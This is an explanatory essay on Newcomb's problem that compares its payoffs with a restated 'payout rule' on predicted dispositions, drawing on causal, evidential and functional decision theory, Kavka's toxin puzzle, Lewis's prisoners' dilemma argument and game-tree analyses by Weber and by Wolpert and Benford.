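# Newcomb's problem as a payout rule on predicted dispositions

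## Newcomb's problem and its restatement as a payout rule

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. According to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal.

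A person faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take only the second box or take both, and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a being with a superb record of predicting people's choices predicted this person's choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the person would take both. The person knows all of this except which prediction the being made.

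Most modern versions make the $1,000 visible. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) points out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original, though the change does not affect the structure of the case. Eliezer Yudkowsky's widely read blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* calls the being Omega, a superintelligence that has been right on all 100 observed occasions and flies off before the person chooses. Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing.

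Nozick stipulated that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the person will choose at random, for example by tossing a coin. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* offers the alternative that Omega can predict coin flips as well. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, insists that the person must have ample time to think after Omega has filled the boxes, because any thinking done before then might influence the prediction.

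### Two arguments from one table

The whole problem fits into four cells.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The person one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The person two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing compares the two choices under each possible prediction. If Omega predicted one-boxing, the million is already in place, and taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If Omega predicted two-boxing, the opaque box is empty, and taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more either way. Under the principle of dominance, an agent should choose an act that is better in every state of the world, provided the act does not affect the state. The choice does not seem to affect the state here, since Omega has already set up the boxes and left.

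Nozick illustrated this well in 1974, when he answered readers' letters in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a Scientific American column. Suppose the far side of the opaque box is transparent, and someone has been staring into it for a week. That does not seem to change the problem, but the onlooker already knows whether the money is there.

The argument for one-boxing starts from Omega's record. Let r be the probability that Omega predicts correctly, and assume for now that r is the same for people who one-box and people who two-box. An act's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

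- One-boxing: r × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when r × $2,000,000 is greater than $1,001,000, which means r must be above 50.05%. At exactly 50.05%, both acts have an expected payoff of $500,500. At 90%, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, and at 99% it is $990,000 and $11,000. The argument therefore works even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, because the large prize is a thousand times the small one.

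The 0.5005 threshold depends on the assumption that Omega predicts one-boxers and two-boxers with equal accuracy. MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox* gives the general condition. Let p₁ be the probability that the opaque box is full given that the person one-boxes, and p₂ the same probability given that the person two-boxes. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff exactly when p₁ − p₂ exceeds the small prize divided by the large one, here 1/1,000. With equal accuracy r, p₁ is r and p₂ is 1 − r, which gives the threshold of 0.5005. But if Omega always predicts one-boxing and 95% of people one-box, it is right 95% of the time even though the box is full whatever anyone does. Then p₁ − p₂ is zero, so even the expected-payoff argument favours two-boxing. Neal therefore includes equal accuracy in the conditions of the problem.

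The threshold also depends on treating every extra dollar as equally valuable. Nozick noted that the threshold would change for anyone who values money differently.

Both arguments use the same four payoffs, so the disagreement must come from somewhere else. Part of it comes from how one describes the possible states of the world. Here is the same problem with different columns, a version that both Nozick and Schmidtz and Wright discuss:

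| | Omega is right | Omega is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates, and if the first column is 90% likely, one-boxing looks like the obvious choice. Nozick formulated the view that dominance reasoning fails whenever the states are correlated with the acts, as the contents of the box are with the person's choice, but he rejected it because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes a disease fatal in the mid-thirties and also produces a tendency toward scholarship. The son somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because people who become academics are more likely to have the gene. His choice of career is evidence about the gene,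 but it does not change who his father was.

If Newcomb's problem is like that, two-boxing is right. But Nozick granted that resemblance to a clear case cannot by itself settle a hard one, and that anyone who offers the parallel must also explain why the hard case feels less clear. The dominance argument did not persuade most of his readers. Of the first 148 who wrote in with an attempted solution, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate among philosophers without a consensus.

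### Three theories of choice

Much of that debate has been about which general theory of rational choice is correct, with Newcomb's problem as the test case.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what it causes. Let q be the agent's estimate of the probability that the million is in the box. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents, so q is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth that plus $1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing whatever q is.

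Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by how good the expected outcome is, given that the agent does it. Arbital describes this as picking the act that would be the best news to receive about oneself. Learning that one has one-boxed is very good news because it means the box is probably full. Under EDT, an agent should one-box whenever Omega's accuracy is above the threshold.

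In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) states the contrast in statistical notation, where A is the act and U is the payoff. An EDT agent picks the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the average payoff among agents who actually do a. A CDT agent picks the act a that maximises E(U(a)), the average payoff if an outside intervention made everyone do a. Such an intervention would come too late to change any prediction, so it could change the payoff only by the extra $1,000.

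Under functional decision theory (FDT), the newest of the three, an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Omega made its prediction by somehow working out what the agent's procedure would lead to, so the output appears in both Omega's prediction and the agent's act. An agent that treats itself as setting both will one-box. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, which covers the family of theories that FDT belongs to, gives a more ordinary example of someone deciding whether to vote. The question is whether they should consider what happens if only their own vote disappears, or what happens if everyone who reasons much as they do stays home too.

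*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) traces the difference between CDT and FDT to how each treats the link between an agent's disposition and its act. The disposition influences both the act and Omega's prediction. When a CDT agent considers acting otherwise, it cuts the link between disposition and act, so the imagined act changes but the prediction does not. When an FDT agent considers acting otherwise, it lets both change.

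CDT's verdict depends on the agent being sure that its act cannot affect the prediction. Neal defends two-boxing when the predictor relies on statistical patterns in what people are like. But if the predictor fully simulates a person's thoughts, Neal argues, the one deliberating cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulation, so CDT too recommends one-boxing.

### The payout rule

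Some people find this setup needlessly elaborate and restate the problem without the boxes or the act of taking them: Omega pays $1,000,000 to those it predicts would one-box and $1,000 to those it predicts would two-box.

The payout rule is an attractive restatement because, if Omega is a perfect predictor, it gives the same people the same money as Newcomb's problem. The cells of the payoff table in which Omega errs never come up, so under either set-up everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000 and everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000.

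The restatement also resembles a much older argument for one-boxing. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) reports a version in which the reasoner assumes that the prediction is always correct and compares 1,000 with 1,000,000. If the problem is only that comparison, the payout rule leaves out nothing essential.

Not everyone accepts the payout rule as a faithful restatement of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the reduction to a choice between two sums as an oversimplification. One-boxing is certain to yield the million if the prediction is certain to be accurate, but the agent would still have done better by taking both boxes. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner's column, made the related complaint that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box and people who take two, when they should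 compare the alternatives open to a single individual. With a perfect Omega, the payout rule consists only of those two averages. Someone who already finds the averages decisive will probably think the rule a faithful summary, but someone who shares Bamberger's worry will think it assumes the point in dispute.

### What Omega is paying for

The rule refers to what people *would* do, and four terms help clarify what that means. Maya, who often borrows a neighbour's car, can serve as an example.

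On Sunday evening Maya fills the tank before she returns the car. This is an **act**, something she does on one occasion. She is also the sort of person who would fill the tank even if the neighbour never checked. A **disposition** like this is a standing fact about her that settles, or makes likely, what she would do in a given situation, so she has it even on days when she doesn't drive.

A **policy** is more detailed. It is a rule that specifies Maya's act, or the probability of each act, for everything she might observe. For example, her policy might be to fill up if the gauge reads below half, not to fill up if it reads higher, and to toss a coin if the gauge is broken. A **type** is any feature that sorts people into kinds, whether or not it works through their choices. Maya's disposition about petrol and her age each put her in a different type.

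Now suppose the neighbour decides on Friday whether to lend Maya the car by guessing whether she would refill it. The neighbour bases this guess on what Maya is like, since she has not yet had the chance to refill it. An insurer that charges every driver under twenty-five a higher premium also goes by what Maya is like, but what she would do at a petrol station does not affect her premium.

Writers on Newcomb's problem do not always distinguish these, and the differences can change who gets paid. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), for instance, the agent's policy is a probability p of one-boxing, which the predictor reads directly. A predictor of accuracy α then predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). If the predictor is perfect, an agent that one-boxes half the time finds the box full half the time.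 Under Nozick's stipulation about random choices, the same agent would find it empty.

The gap between act and disposition matters even more. A defender of CDT can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before Omega arrives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational once the boxes are on the table. This is the basis of the common reply that the riches went to the irrational. In Newcomb's problem, this position can judge a person's disposition and their act separately. Under the payout rule, Omega predicts what someone would do and pays them without ever presenting the boxes, so it is unclear whether that person has anything left to decide.

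## What the payout rule keeps and what it leaves out

The two problems are easier to compare if we write down what each one pays. Let A be the agent's act and P be Omega's prediction, each of which is either "one" or "both". Newcomb's problem pays

N(A, P) = $1,000,000 if P is "one", plus $1,000 if A is "both".

The payout rule pays

R(P) = $1,000,000 if P is "one", and $1,000 if P is "both".

The act appears in N but not in R. There are only four combinations of act and prediction, so we can check them all.

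| Act | Prediction | Newcomb's problem | Payout rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both | One | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One | Both | $0 | $1,000 |

The functions agree when the act matches the prediction and differ by $1,000 when it doesn't. The payout rule R(P) equals N(P, P), which is Newcomb's problem with the prediction substituted for the act, so nobody can receive $1,001,000 or $0 under it.

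The dominance argument compares the two acts under each possible prediction. Each comparison uses one sum that the payout rule keeps and one that it leaves out, so nobody can state or answer the argument using the rule alone.

For some philosophers, this is enough to disqualify the restatement. José Luis Bermúdez, quoted in the blog post *Against Newcomb* (2025), lists five conditions for a Newcomb problem: one act pays more than the other in every state, correctly predicted one-boxing pays more than correctly predicted two-boxing, the acts have no causal influence on the states, the states still depend probabilistically on the acts, and CDT and EDT give conflicting advice. The payout rule keeps the million larger than the thousand, as the second condition requires, but it fails the first condition (dominance), so CDT and EDT no longer conflict.

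A one-boxer might reply that a perfect Omega never errs, so the missing sums were never available. The philosopher Terence Horgan developed this reply in terms of what an agent has the power to do, and *Against Newcomb* reproduces his argument. In it, an agent knows that she will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000, without knowing which she will do. She therefore lacks the power to falsify the prediction. The best outcome within her power is the million, so she should one-box.

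Horgan also restated the dominance argument in terms of power: whether or not the million is in the box, taking both boxes brings about the better of the two outcomes within the chooser's power. Horgan favoured one-boxing but could not show that it was the only rational choice.

A commenter on the forum post *Involuntary one-boxers* made the same point with a payoff table that has an X in each of the two cells where the choice doesn't match the prediction. According to the commenter, the whole debate is about whether anyone can reach an X. The payout rule deletes those cells, which grants the one-boxer the disputed premise without argument.

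### When Omega makes mistakes

If Omega sometimes errs, the two problems pay different amounts on average. Suppose it is right 90% of the time about both kinds of people.

| | Newcomb's problem | Payout rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000 | 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100 |
| Two-boxers | 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000 | 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900 |

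The payout rule gives one-boxers an extra $100 on average because the one in ten whom Omega misjudges now get $1,000 instead of nothing. It costs two-boxers $100 on average because the one in ten whom Omega misjudges now get $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000. One-boxers' average advantage therefore rises from $799,000 to $799,200.

If Omega's accuracy is r, one-boxers' expected advantage over two-boxers is $2,000,000 × r − $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem and $1,998,000 × r − $999,000 under the payout rule. The two differ by $2,000 × (1 − r), which is zero only if Omega is perfect. This difference is small, but it changes the accuracy above which one-boxers do better, from 50.05% in Newcomb's problem to 50% under the payout rule. At 50.02%, two-boxers are ahead by $600 on average in Newcomb's problem and behind by about $400 under the payout rule.

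The more important change is who controls the $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, anyone who takes both boxes gets the visible $1,000, whatever Omega predicted. Under the payout rule, Omega gives the $1,000 to the people it has classed as two-boxers. A one-boxer can therefore receive it if Omega misclassifies them, and a two-boxer cannot add it to a million.

Under the payout rule, an agent that gives probability q to a one-boxing prediction expects q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 whatever it does. Two-boxing therefore no longer earns an extra $1,000, which was CDT's only reason to prefer it.

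David Lewis's description of the two sides in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* helps explain why the restatement appeals to one of them. One-boxers see the situation as a choice between a million and a thousand. Two-boxers, including Lewis, reply that they "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". Lewis calls the million a "pre-reward" to avoid suggesting that the act causes it. On this view, the agent chooses only whether to take the thousand, which is the choice that the payout rule removes.

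### Three versions of the restatement

The payout rule doesn't specify when the agent acts, or whether it acts at all. People who use it could have any of three situations in mind.

In the hypothetical version, Omega works out what a person would do in Newcomb's problem, pays them accordingly and leaves without offering them the boxes. The person has no options to choose between, so CDT and EDT don't apply. But we still need the original problem to define what Omega is predicting, because "would one-box" means "would leave the $1,000 behind if Omega set up those boxes".

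In the hypothetical version, it is also less clear what would make the prediction correct. *Involuntary one-boxers* describes people with muscle spasms who choose by pressing a button. Some mean to two-box but hit the one-box button by accident. A predictor who is good at predicting button presses will have filled the box for them, whatever their disposition was. A comment on another forum post, *Decision theory should be about making “winning” decision*, similarly argues that a perfect Omega would account for a bolt of lightning that switches someone's choice. In both cases Omega predicts what the person will actually do, including any effects of spasms or lightning. In the hypothetical version the person never makes the choice, so Omega has to judge what they would do under some assumed conditions, which the payout rule doesn't specify. This also means nobody can check whether Omega is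 90% accurate by watching what people do.

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A person faces the usual two boxes, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if it worked out that the person would *two-box* in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. People disposed to one-box in the ordinary problem then leave with $1,000, and those disposed to two-box leave with $1,001,000. Their actual choice determines whether they get the thousand, while the million depends on what they would do in the ordinary problem, which nobody offers them. The hypothetical version of the payout rule is like Newcomb's Revenge, except that it offers no real choice and rewards the disposition to one-box.

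In the idle-choice version, Omega pays according to its prediction and then lets the person choose, but the choice doesn't affect the money. For example, Omega could transfer the payment to the person's bank account and then ask them to press a button marked "one" or a button marked "both". This gives Omega a real act to predict. An EDT agent presses "one" because doing so is good news about the payment. If Omega is 90% accurate, people who press "one" receive an average of $900,100, while those who press "both" receive an average of $100,900. A CDT agent is indifferent and can also press "one" without losing anything, so the theories don't recommend conflicting acts.

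The conflict between CDT and EDT returns if pressing "both" also pays one cent. CDT then recommends pressing "both" however accurate Omega is, since the payment has already gone through and the cent is a gain. EDT still recommends pressing "one". The thousand in Newcomb's problem plays the same role as this cent, and the payout rule includes no such gain.

In the program version, the person chooses before Omega looks, by writing a computer program that will take one box or both. Omega reads the program, predicts what it will do and fills the boxes accordingly. Then the program runs, and the person keeps whatever it takes. If Omega reads the program correctly, a one-boxing program earns $1,000,000 and a two-boxing program earns $1,000. It doesn't help to write a program that includes a promise to take one box but then takes both, because Omega can read both parts.

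Choosing which program to submit is a real decision, and CDT and EDT agree about it. The choice causally affects Omega's prediction, so the dominance argument doesn't apply, and a CDT agent counts the million among the effects of submitting a one-boxing program. An EDT agent reaches the same answer because submitting that program is evidence that the box contains the million. If Omega predicts from the program alone, with 90% accuracy, the expected payoff under both theories is $900,000 for the one-boxing program and $101,000 for the two-boxing program.

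With a perfect reader, the payout rule is a complete and accurate payoff table for someone choosing a program. One option pays a million and the other pays a thousand. But that person decides earlier than the person in Newcomb's problem. *The Newcomb Problem*, a paper in *Synthese*, draws the line at the moment when the predictor gets the information it will use. It advises people to commit to one-boxing before that point, while they can still influence whether the million goes into the box. It nonetheless holds that the evidence supports two-boxing as the rational option.

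Schwarz agrees about committing early, and takes it to mean turning one's future self into an automaton that is sure to one-box. When the boxes arrive, that future self carries out the plan without deciding anything. So in Schwarz's view, a rational agent might end up one-boxing without rationally deciding to do so then.

People do seem to confuse the two decisions. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. They argued that *committing* to one-boxing would make it likely that the million was in the box. Many of them agreed that their reasoning would also favour one-boxing if both boxes were transparent. EDT recommends two-boxing in that case, because someone who can see what is in the box learns nothing about it from their choice. The students' argument is good for the program version, but it is much less clear that it helps someone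 who first hears of the problem after Omega has left.

Chappell argues in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that a disposition can be well worth having even when acting on it is foolish. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Tom always carries out his threats, and he straps on a bomb to make his neighbour Joe shine his shoes. Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore threats at any cost. Tom can see this and leaves him alone, so taking the pill was a good decision. But Tom later threatens Joe by mistake, Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb kills them both. A defender of FDT would resist Chappell's conclusion for Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent facing the boxes chooses as if it were still settling what its program does, so it sees no difference between the program version and the original. That is a substantial claim about rational choice, and leaving the later choice out of the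 payout rule can't establish it.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Choosing a disposition may also be harder than submitting a program. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a vial of toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in their account by ten the next morning. They can then change their mind about drinking the toxin and still keep the money. The contract forbids hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

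The person knows that by tomorrow afternoon the million will either be in the account or not, and that drinking the toxin will only make them ill, so they will have no reason to drink it. Since they can see this tonight, they can't sincerely intend to drink it, even though the intention is worth a million dollars. Kavka explains this by saying that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. A person can't adopt an intention just because it would pay, any more than they can believe something just because the belief would pay.

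The toxin puzzle's payoffs have the same shape as those in Newcomb's problem, with a million dollars for being in the right state and a small loss from the act that goes with it. The best combination would be to intend to drink and then not drink, which corresponds to the $1,001,000 cell. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the optimal course of action, but the result was irrational, which made the model useless to a rational player. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) argues that both puzzles illustrate that someone can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

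But the billionaire pays for an intention at midnight, whereas Omega pays according to a prediction of the act. The person in Kavka's story remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to find that earlier winners were exactly the people who went on to drink. Instead, the person learns that they are the first to get the offer or, in an alternative Kavka mentions, that past winners drank less often than past losers. So drinking isn't good evidence of having won. By the afternoon the person can also check their bank balance, which makes the case more like Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

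The toxin puzzle also depends on the agent having a reason not to perform the later act. If the vial held water, anyone could intend to drink it and collect the million. The idle-choice version of the payout rule is similar, since an agent loses nothing by being willing to press "one". In the hypothetical version, a person gets the million only if they would give up $1,000 in the imagined situation. If Kavka is right, they can't become that sort of person just by noticing the reward. Writing a one-boxing program avoids the difficulty, because anyone who can write programs can write that one at will.

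### How much of the story Lewis removes

Someone who likes the payout rule might say that the boxes, aliens and predictions are inessential, and that philosophers have been removing them for decades. The best precedent is Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). In a prisoners' dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In Lewis's version, two separated prisoners can each take a transparent box holding $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other doesn't take the $1,000. Each prisoner's possible payoffs are the same four sums as in Newcomb's problem.

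To show that the two problems are really one, Lewis reduces Newcomb's problem to three points:

- I am offered a thousand dollars, and I can take it or leave it.
- I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
- I get the million if and only if a certain process has an outcome that could justify predicting that I will leave the thousand.

The payout rule leaves out much of the usual story. The process could happen before, during or even after the choice, as long as the agent can't affect it. Nobody needs to make a prediction either, since a computer could run the process and send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box. The process might consist of watching a replica of the agent face a replica of the problem, and Lewis allows the replica to be an atom-for-atom copy, a scale model or a pattern of beads on an abacus.

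The replica doesn't have to be a good one. Lewis averages the agent's confidence that the prediction is correct over the two acts, and finds that the two conceptions of rationality conflict whenever that average is above (1 + r)/2, where r is here the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005. A fellow prisoner in the same predicament can serve as a rather poor replica, and Newcomb's problem then becomes the prisoners' dilemma. Lewis is willing to call the situation a version of Newcomb's problem even below the threshold, where everyone agrees on taking the thousand, because it satisfies the three points.

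The boxes can be removed too. Lewis mentions that the prisoners might instead face a long sentence and a short one, where escaping the long one costs a million and escaping the short one costs a thousand. But the offer of the thousand remains when all these details are removed. This offer is the first of the three points, and the payout rule leaves it out.

Under the payout rule, each prisoner would get $1,000,000 if the other cooperates and $1,000 if the other betrays them, regardless of their own choice. Neither would gain anything from betrayal, so the rule removes the dilemma.

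*Against Newcomb* reports that Bermúdez rejects Lewis's conclusion about the prisoners. Bermúdez argues that each player's choice in a prisoners' dilemma must be independent of the other's, and that assuming both reason alike turns a two-person game into a problem for a single chooser. This objection is to Lewis's final step, from replicas to fellow prisoners, and doesn't affect the claim that the story works without boxes or an advance prediction. Bermúdez's own first condition also keeps the extra payoff that makes taking both boxes dominant.

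Lewis's argument supports a version without boxes. Omega offers a person $1,000, which they can accept or refuse. It has already sent $1,000,000 to their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse, and nothing if it predicted that they would accept. They can't check the account until they have answered. This version has the same payoff function as Newcomb's problem, with refusing in place of one-boxing, and all four of its payoffs are possible. CDT recommends accepting the $1,000, and EDT recommends refusing it if Omega is accurate enough.

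## Game trees in which the predictor or the agent moves first

Omega acts before the person in the bank-account version and after them in the program version. The order matters because CDT favours one-boxing only in the program version. Game theorists show the order with a game tree, since a payoff table leaves it out.

A game tree branches from a single point, called the root. Each branching point, or node, belongs to one player, and the branches leaving it are the moves that player can make. Every path ends at a leaf, which lists what each player gets. If a player can't see an earlier move, they can't tell which of two or more nodes they have reached. These nodes form an information set, a concept that *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) credits to von Neumann. The player has to make the same move at every node in the set.

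The usual way to solve a game tree is backward induction. It starts with the last player to move, works out what that player would do at each of their nodes, and then steps back to the player before them, who can foresee those choices. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) gives a simple example. Peter can refuse to trade with Mary, in which case both get 0, or he can trust her and hand over his goods. Mary can then keep her side of the bargain, so that both get 1, or cheat, so that she gets 2 and he gets −1. She would cheat, because she prefers 2 to 1. Peter foresees this and refuses, because he prefers 0 to −1. Both get 0, although an honest trade would have given each of them 1.

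### The same four leaves in two orders

To solve a game tree for Newcomb's problem, we also need payoffs for Omega. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) gives Omega 0 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, which is enough to make it want to predict correctly. The possible outcomes are then the same whoever moves first.

| Omega's move | Agent's move | Agent gets | Omega gets |
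|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the box | Take one | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| Fill the box | Take both | $1,001,000 | −1 |
| Leave it empty | Take one | $0 | −1 |
| Leave it empty | Take both | $1,000 | 0 |

In the Omega-first tree, Omega either fills the box or leaves it empty, and each branch leads to a node where the agent takes one box or both. The agent can't see inside the box, so these two nodes form one information set. That would often make backward induction harder, but here the dominance argument applies because taking both boxes is better at either node, so the agent takes both. Omega foresees this and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

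In the agent-first tree, the agent moves at the root, committing to take one box or both. Omega sees this commitment before moving, so its two nodes are in separate information sets and it can respond differently at each. It fills the opaque box if the agent committed to one-boxing and leaves it empty if the agent committed to two-boxing. The agent is therefore choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and commits to one box.

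Economists call this second arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower observes the commitment and responds. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) discusses how committing can help the leader and sometimes the other player too. Here it earns the agent an extra $999,000 and leaves Omega no worse off, since Omega predicts correctly in both trees. But the commitment has to be binding. If the agent could reconsider after Omega had filled the box, the tree would have one more node at the end, where the agent would take both boxes by backward induction. Omega would foresee that and ignore the commitment.

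Weber reports a less fanciful case from John Broome with the same structure. A government would most like to expand the money supply when nobody expects it, because this raises employment. Its second choice is not to expand when nobody expects it to, which changes nothing. Its third is to expand when everyone expects it, which only causes inflation, and its last is not to expand when everyone expects it to, which causes a recession. The government ranks these outcomes in the same order as a player in Newcomb's problem ranks $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. Once the public has formed its expectations, the government does better by expanding, whatever those expectations are. The public knows this and expects expansion, so the result is inflation. A government that could bind itself in advance would get its second choice instead.

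Neither tree matches Newcomb's problem very well. In the agent-first tree, Omega responds to the agent's choice instead of predicting it. In the Omega-first tree, Omega is right only because it can work out what any rational agent would do. If an unusual person took only the opaque box, Omega would have left it empty and been wrong, whereas in the original story Omega is good at predicting both one-boxers and two-boxers. Omega also doesn't usually have aims of its own in the story. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that writers on Newcomb's problem generally assume the predictor follows a fixed rule.

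### Wolpert and Benford's two games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games without realising it. (Benford had written papers with Newcomb, who said he would just take the one box, because why fight a God-like being?)

Let y be the agent's choice and g be Omega's prediction. Their joint distribution gives the probability of each of the four combinations, and there are two ways to factor it:

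- Pr(y, g) = Pr(g | y) × Pr(y)
- Pr(y, g) = Pr(y | g) × Pr(g)

Both equations hold for any pair of variables. The disagreement is about which factors the agent controls.

Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful. Fearful uses the first equation and thinks that Omega's skill fixes Pr(g | y), the probability of each prediction given the choice, while the agent sets Pr(y). If Omega is 90% accurate and the agent one-boxes with probability b, the agent's expected payoff is

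b × $900,000 + (1 − b) × $101,000.

This is highest when b is 1, so Fearful one-boxes.

The two-boxer, whom they call Realist, uses the second equation. Realist chooses after Omega and without seeing the prediction, and takes this to mean that the agent can set the same probabilities of one-boxing and two-boxing whatever Omega predicted. Then Pr(y | g) is just Pr(y), and the joint distribution becomes Pr(y) × Pr(g), where Omega sets Pr(g). If Omega predicts one-boxing with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is

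q × $1,000,000 + (1 − b) × $1,000.

This is highest when b is 0, so Realist two-boxes. Each answer is optimal in its own game, and Wolpert and Benford conclude that the paradox arises because the question doesn't specify the game.

An agent can play both games at once only if it is certain to do one thing. In Realist's game, Omega predicts one-boxing with probability q whatever the agent does, so it is right about one-boxers with probability q and about two-boxers with probability 1 − q. These accuracies add up to 100%, so Omega can't be 90% accurate about both. If the agent is certain to do one thing, Omega only has to be accurate about that act. Wolpert and Benford note that an agent in that position should be certain to one-box.

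A longer version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), goes through the possible ways of merging the games. Pairing Fearful's agent with Realist's Omega reproduces Realist's game. The other combinations let the players make choices that together violate the laws of probability.

*New publication in Synthese*, a notice from the Warsaw research centre ICFO, describes a 2021 paper that builds on this analysis and offers "a crucial correction to their formal proof". The paper's version of the proof starts from the fact that, for any two variables, Pr(y | g) = Pr(y) holds exactly when Pr(g | y) = Pr(g). Two-boxers accept the first equation, since they treat the choice as independent of the forecast. One-boxers reject the second, since an accurate forecast has to vary with the choice. The two positions therefore contradict each other, and the problem lacks the causal information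 needed to decide between them. The argument works only if the agent might choose either option, because a forecast about someone who is certain to one-box can be perfect without ever varying.

Realist's game is the weak point in this analysis. Neal objects that it discards the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's skill. Two-boxers can accept that skill, because CDT uses the same estimate of whether the box is full for both acts without assuming that the choice and the prediction are statistically independent.

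Wolpert and Benford point out that their analysis doesn't mention time, so it would be the same if Omega made its "prediction" after the choice, even by watching the agent choose. They think this makes the two positions clearer, since Fearful expects Omega to see the choice and Realist expects to be able to hide it completely. But if Omega watches first and fills the box afterwards, CDT recommends one-boxing. Their analysis treats the two cases alike, so it leaves out the causal difference that two-boxers care about.

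### Weber's uncertain order of moves

Weber keeps both orders of play and lets the agent be unsure which one applies. The being first puts an amount x, either $1,000,000 or nothing, in the opaque box. The agent then chooses without seeing x. The agent assigns probability p to the being then having the ability to observe the choice and change what is in the box.

Backward induction starts with the being's chance to revise. A being that wants to have been right will make sure the box is full for a one-boxer and empty for a two-boxer. The agent's expected payoffs are therefore:

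- One-boxing: (1 − p) × x + p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − p) × x

The term with x is the same in both, so what the being put in the box at the start makes no difference. A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about the average payoff, should one-box if p × $1,000,000 is at least $1,000, that is, if p is at least 0.001. An agent who thinks there is a 1% chance that the being can still change the box's contents gains $9,000 on average by one-boxing. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because Weber's being, like Nozick's, leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises.

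When p is 0, this is the Omega-first tree, and when p is 1, the outcome is the same as in the agent-first tree. Weber notes that Nature could equally well pick the order of moves at the start, with p as the probability that the agent chooses first.

The threshold of one in a thousand is the same as MathWorld's because one-boxing in Weber's model raises the probability that the box ends up full by exactly p. MathWorld's condition covers any correlation between the choice and the contents, whereas in Weber's model the choice affects the contents, so a CDT agent can accept Weber's calculation.

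For people who aren't risk-neutral, the threshold depends on what was in the box at the start. If someone values money by its square root, Weber's formulas give a threshold of about 3.2% when the box starts empty and about 0.05% when it starts full, since an extra thousand means little to someone who already has a million.

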